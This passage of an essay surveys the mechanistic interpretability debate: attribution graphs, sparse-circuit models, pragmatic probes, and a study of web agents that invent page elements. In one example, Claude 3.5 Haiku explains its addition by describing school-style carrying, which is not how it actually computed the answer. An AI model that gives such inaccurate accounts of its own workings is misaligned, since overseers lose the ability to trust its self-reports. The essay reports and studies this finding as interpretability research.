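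They model the principle on the idea that any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and they hope that some minds are similarly universal when it comes to explanation. The analogy needs more support than they give it, because a person with a pencil can already simulate a language model by doing the multiplications. Doing the 57 years of arithmetic behind one mammogram would be such a simulation, and the person who did it would understand hardly any more than before. To prove that people can understand any model, one would have to show that they can do something better than simulate it.

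The weak principle is more plausible but may not be enough for safety. If a model gave a billion answers a day and people understood 99.9% of them, a million a day would remain unexplained. Those might be harmless oddities or the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good argument against even the weak principle should make researchers reconsider whether to work on mechanistic interpretability.

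### Attribution graphs

Anthropic has made the best-known attempt to follow computations inside a commercial language model. Its 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* describes how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to the model's next word.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which substitutes for the model's feed-forward layers. It imitates those layers using features, only a few of which are active at any time. Features generally have clearer meanings than neurons, and each can contribute to later layers as well as its own. The researchers then run a single prompt and calculate the direct effect of every active feature on other features and on the scores of possible next words. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the graph of these effects will have an arrow worth 2 from "Texas"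 to "Austin".

The substitute isn't perfect, so the graph also includes error nodes. According to *circuit-tracer*, the PyPI page for an open-source version of the tools, these are linked with the features, input words and output scores. An error node stands for the difference between what a layer did and what the features reproduce. If a layer adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and its features account for 2.4, the other 0.6 belongs to an error node. A researcher can tell from the node that something in that layer mattered, but not what it was.

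The graphs can show that information moved from one word to another, but they don't show why an attention head moved it, because the transcoder replaces only the feed-forward layers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues couldn't say why the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small attend where they do.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one example, the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the answer's rough size, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it did the sum, the model instead describes carrying the one, the method taught in school, so its description is a poor guide to its mechanism.

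The addition example is good evidence for the optimists. Few people would have guessed this method, but anyone can follow it and use it to predict what would happen if part of it changed. If a researcher disrupted only the estimate, the model should give wrong answers that still end in 5. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights another result from the companion paper, that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. An account of one prompt can therefore apply to others, although a graph by itself covers only one prompt.

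To check a graph, researchers change a feature's value and see whether the model's output changes as the arrows predict. This check matters because the graph describes the substitute as well as the model, and because a different training run can produce different features. The checks are most convincing when they also test a feature's label. A feature labeled "Texas" might respond to cowboys instead, and the Dallas question alone would not reveal the mistake.

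*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem with labels is more fundamental. It treats features, circuits and graphs as surrogates, simplified objects that people build to have something they can read. The concepts in a surrogate may come from the person who built it, though they look like the model's own.

They compare two ways for a clinic to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. One is a score that adds 1 for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients who score at least 2 see the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5 while her troponin result is pending, and 2.5 when it comes back raised, so all the staff can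 see that the troponin result changed the decision. The other way is to ask a chatbot, which gives sensible reasons. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed from raised to normal, it replies, "It depends on the overall picture".

Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable when its users can change something and foresee the effect, and that access to its internal workings doesn't provide this. In the imagined clinic, a researcher could in principle use an attribution graph to find out what would reverse the chatbot's advice. But a doctor with a patient waiting couldn't draw and test one, so an explanation that researchers can follow may still be of no use to the people who rely on the model.

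Computers can also draw these graphs faster than people can read them. When Anthropic released its tools, it included graphs that its researchers hadn't analysed and invited others to look for interesting circuits in them. Researchers from Neuronpedia's partner organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since repeated and extended the work.

### Networks trained to have few connections

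Another approach is to train a network that people can follow from the start. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 in which training forces the vast majority of the weights to be zero. Each neuron in these models connects to a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary model.

The researchers chose a set of simple tasks, removed as much of each model as they could while leaving it able to do the task, and looked at what was left. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

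The circuit for this task is small enough to describe completely. It uses five channels that carry information between layers, two neurons in the model's first feed-forward layer, and parts of a single attention head in a later layer. The two neurons turn the opening quotation mark into two signals, one for its presence and one for its type. At the end of the text, the attention head uses the first signal to find the earlier mark and copies its type, and the model then predicts the matching mark. The circuit can do the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they remove only the circuit's few connections.

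A reader can use this account to look for mistakes the model might make. For example, the text "it's late" has an apostrophe between its double quotes. If the circuit treats the apostrophe as a quotation mark, the model may close the text with a single quote. This would have to be tested, but a reader can work out what to test from the account more easily than from a list of weights.

Among models of the same size, those with more weights set to zero had simpler circuits but were worse at predicting text. Larger models did better on both counts, so a developer could make up for the loss by using a bigger network, although sparse models are inefficient to train and run. At least for simple tasks, then, how briefly a model can be accurately explained depends partly on its training.

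OpenAI also reports that its researchers could only partly explain how a model did a slightly harder task, working out what type of data a variable holds, though the partial explanation still predicted the model's behaviour. The sparse models are much smaller than the most capable ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained. A sparse model also shows only that a network can do a task in a readable way. To learn how an existing model does the task, researchers have to study that model, and OpenAI hopes eventually to do this by extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models.

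### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Many researchers now work without waiting for the dispute to be settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers judge a method by whether it helps with tasks chosen to stand in for real safety problems.

Disappointing results encouraged this change. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, after a simple baseline did better than the autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. OpenAI, which describes its sparse models as a "very ambitious bet", says mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

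The pragmatic standard guards against explanations that merely sound good, but a method can meet it without explaining anything. A thermometer, for example, reliably detects a fever but doesn't identify its cause. A recent study of web agents shows the same gap between detection and explanation in a language model.

### An agent that invents buttons

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, for example by clicking and typing on websites, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that try to use parts of a web page that don't exist. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. When they asked it to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's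 site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were attempts to use parts of a page that didn't exist.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise when the model was about to invent something. Even before the model had written a word, the probe scored 0.80, meaning that given one invented action and one valid one, it would pick out the invented one 80% of the time.

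They then used a similar probe to steer the model, pushing its activations away from the direction that predicts invented actions. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all the actions, the number invented would fall from about 33 in every 100 to about 10. This is a success by the pragmatic standard, and it supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that people can control a model through broad patterns of activity without knowing its circuits.

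The attempts to find the circuit were much less successful. The researchers amplified some components and weakened others, but their best combination corrected only 8.9% of the inventions. They could make the model produce errors by disturbing components one at a time, but these differed from its natural mistakes, which are sensible names for things that are not on the page. Amplifying one feed-forward layer tenfold, for example, produced a meaningless string of characters.

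Aghzal and colleagues had more success showing which part of the input mattered. Scrambling the list of available actions made the model much less likely to write "Search", and restoring one internal state raised the probability by up to 0.36. The same test on the task description recovered hardly any of the probability. But they couldn't tell which property of the list leads the model to invent an action. For about half of the valid actions, the agent didn't need the list because it had used the same item earlier and could copy it from its history.

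Activation patching needs closely matched inputs, which agents rarely provide. The researchers tried to make matched pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were on different pages and no longer comparable.

The steering had a weakness that an explanation might have revealed in advance. When the researchers presented the same list of actions as numbered lines instead of in a data format called JSON, the probe became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction it relied on partly reflected the format. A small change to the task also weakened the Chinchilla result. This makes pragmatic success look less secure, because someone who controls a model without knowing why the control works doesn't know when it will stop working.

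The study doesn't rule out that the agent's mistake has a mechanism people could follow. It covers one fairly small model and one kind of failure, and the sparse autoencoder the researchers tried had learned its features from ordinary text, not from agents doing tasks. Small networks have also resisted full explanation, so a failure at this size can't be attributed to size alone. But the agent's mistake is much closer to the failures that worry people than a missing quotation mark, and current methods did much less to explain it.

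### What would settle the dispute

Hendrycks and Hiscott think short accounts lose the edge cases. They don't name a result that would change their minds, but their argument implies that the best answer would be a short account of some behaviour in a large model that predicts its rare failures and is written down before anyone has seen them. Since they object to the field's record as well as its theory, the account would also have to predict those failures better than a simple probe does.

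It is harder to say what would count against the optimists, because a researcher who fails to find an explanation can always say that one exists but hasn't been found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept a disproof of the weak principle, but nobody can attempt one until somebody defines "most important behaviour" and the complexity classes. Sparse networks could provide evidence sooner. The optimists' case would be stronger if OpenAI's researchers train more capable models and the circuits for harder tasks stay small. If the circuits grow until nobody can read them, or if each new behaviour needs a new set of exceptions, Robinson's conclusion will look right for artificial networks too.

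Aghzal and colleagues want a benchmark for agents in which researchers know what triggered each failure. Researchers could then give one group of people a mechanistic account of the agent and another group only a record of its past mistakes. Both groups would predict which web pages, among ones they hadn't seen, would lead the agent to invent a search box, and say what change to the page would prevent it. Some pages should list their actions in an unfamiliar format, since the probe failed on such pages.
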